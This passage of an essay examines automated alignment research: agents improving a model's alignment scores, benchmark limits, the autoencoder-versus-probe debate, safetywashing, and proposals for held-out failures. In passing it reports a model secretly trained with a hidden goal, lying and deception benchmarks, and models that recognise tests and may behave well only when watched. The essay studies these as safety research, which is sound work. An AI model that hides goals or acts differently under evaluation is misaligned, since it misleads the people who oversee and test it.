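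One experiment came closer to the situation that worries alignment researchers. The team had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released.

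Unlike the April study, this one improved a version of a production model. But the 65 percent came from an audit whose score Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve, while in the main experiments the same kind of audit had served as an independent test. The team also did not find out whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which could undo it.

People already know about the ten failures, which may not be true of the next dangerous one. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks, so an agent has no score to improve. Others may appear only when a model works for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. The version of the study on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The other version's title includes "Well-characterized", which better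 describes what the agents achieved.

### Two reassessments of human work

Human alignment researchers have also made measurable progress and then disagreed about how much it mattered. For example, they spent several years improving sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often match a feature to a concept. Researchers could verify that their autoencoders were reproducing a model's activity more accurately with fewer active features.

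In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing sparse autoencoders on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler kind of classifier, and the team decided to give work on autoencoders lower priority. Other researchers replied that a probe can find only what someone has trained it to detect, while an autoencoder may reveal a concept nobody expected. In an Anthropic exercise that month, investigators used autoencoders, among other tools, to uncover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. The disagreement was mostly about which task mattered, so a more accurate autoencoder would not have settled it.

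In the other example, the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of the same models' general capability. On several benchmarks the two rose closely together, so a developer could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. If the more capable model makes fewer false statements, that is still an improvement, but the improvement would probably have happened without any safety research, so the research deserves less credit for it.

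Researchers responded partly by designing better benchmarks. In 2025 Ren and others introduced MASK, which measures lying separately from factual error, and found that more capable models were more accurate but not more honest. The safetywashing objection applies less to the August study than to many earlier results, because the team compared each model with itself before and after a short period of training.

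### Choosing questions and naming decisions

Leaving the choice of questions to people may not solve the problem, since they can easily choose a question because it has a benchmark. People chose the questions in the 2026 studies, and Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now designing good evaluations, since agents can do so much of the rest. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI systems will show, using what happened in earlier generations. People could then build some of the missing benchmarks in advance.

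This leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever decides which research directions deserve resources. Bowkis and colleagues count that decision among the tasks that people judge badly. If developers also let agents design the benchmarks, a flaw in one could affect every later study that used it. Having several groups choose questions independently would help, because one group may see value that another missed, just as a second NeurIPS committee can accept a paper that the first undervalued.

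Another remedy is to state, before an experiment begins, which decision its result would change. A result that could not change any decision has no value of information, though it may have other kinds of value. Chen and colleagues' agents already had to write a short paper about each method before seeing its score, and could not change the paper afterwards. The agents could also state in the paper who would act on the result and how large an improvement would persuade them.

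The April test on Claude Sonnet 4 shows how this might work. Anthropic could have said in advance that it would adopt the method only if the improvement was clearly larger than the noise. An improvement of half a point would then have led it to reject the method. But unless the person who makes the decision commits to it, the statement could become a formality, because almost any researcher can think of a decision that a result might affect. The requirement also suits some research less well. Bowkis and colleagues want a theory of how AI systems generalise from their training, which could matter enormously even if no one can name a decision it would change next month.

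### Testing methods on unfamiliar failures

Developers can also test a method on failures that nobody used in developing it. The August study did this only in part. For example, its hidden benchmark for deception still tested deception. When Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, it could see all ten failures, and the team rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. This was sensible, because reducing one failure can increase another, but it left no unseen failure on which to test the method.

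A simple improvement would be to let agents work on nine failures and then measure the tenth. Repeating this ten times, with a different failure hidden each time, would show how often a method helps with a problem it was not designed for. If deception fell even though agents had worked only on the other nine failures, a developer would have some reason to hope that the method would also reduce failures nobody had identified.

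Researchers could run a harder test using models from several years ago. They would let agents study those models and see only the failures that people had described by then. They would then apply the methods the agents developed to newer models and measure failures that people first noticed later. The agents would have to run on models that had not learned about those later failures in training, which might make them much weaker researchers.

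Even this would cover only systems that people have been able to examine. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their larger models more likely to notice a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. A future system might be much better at recognising tests than any model examined so far.
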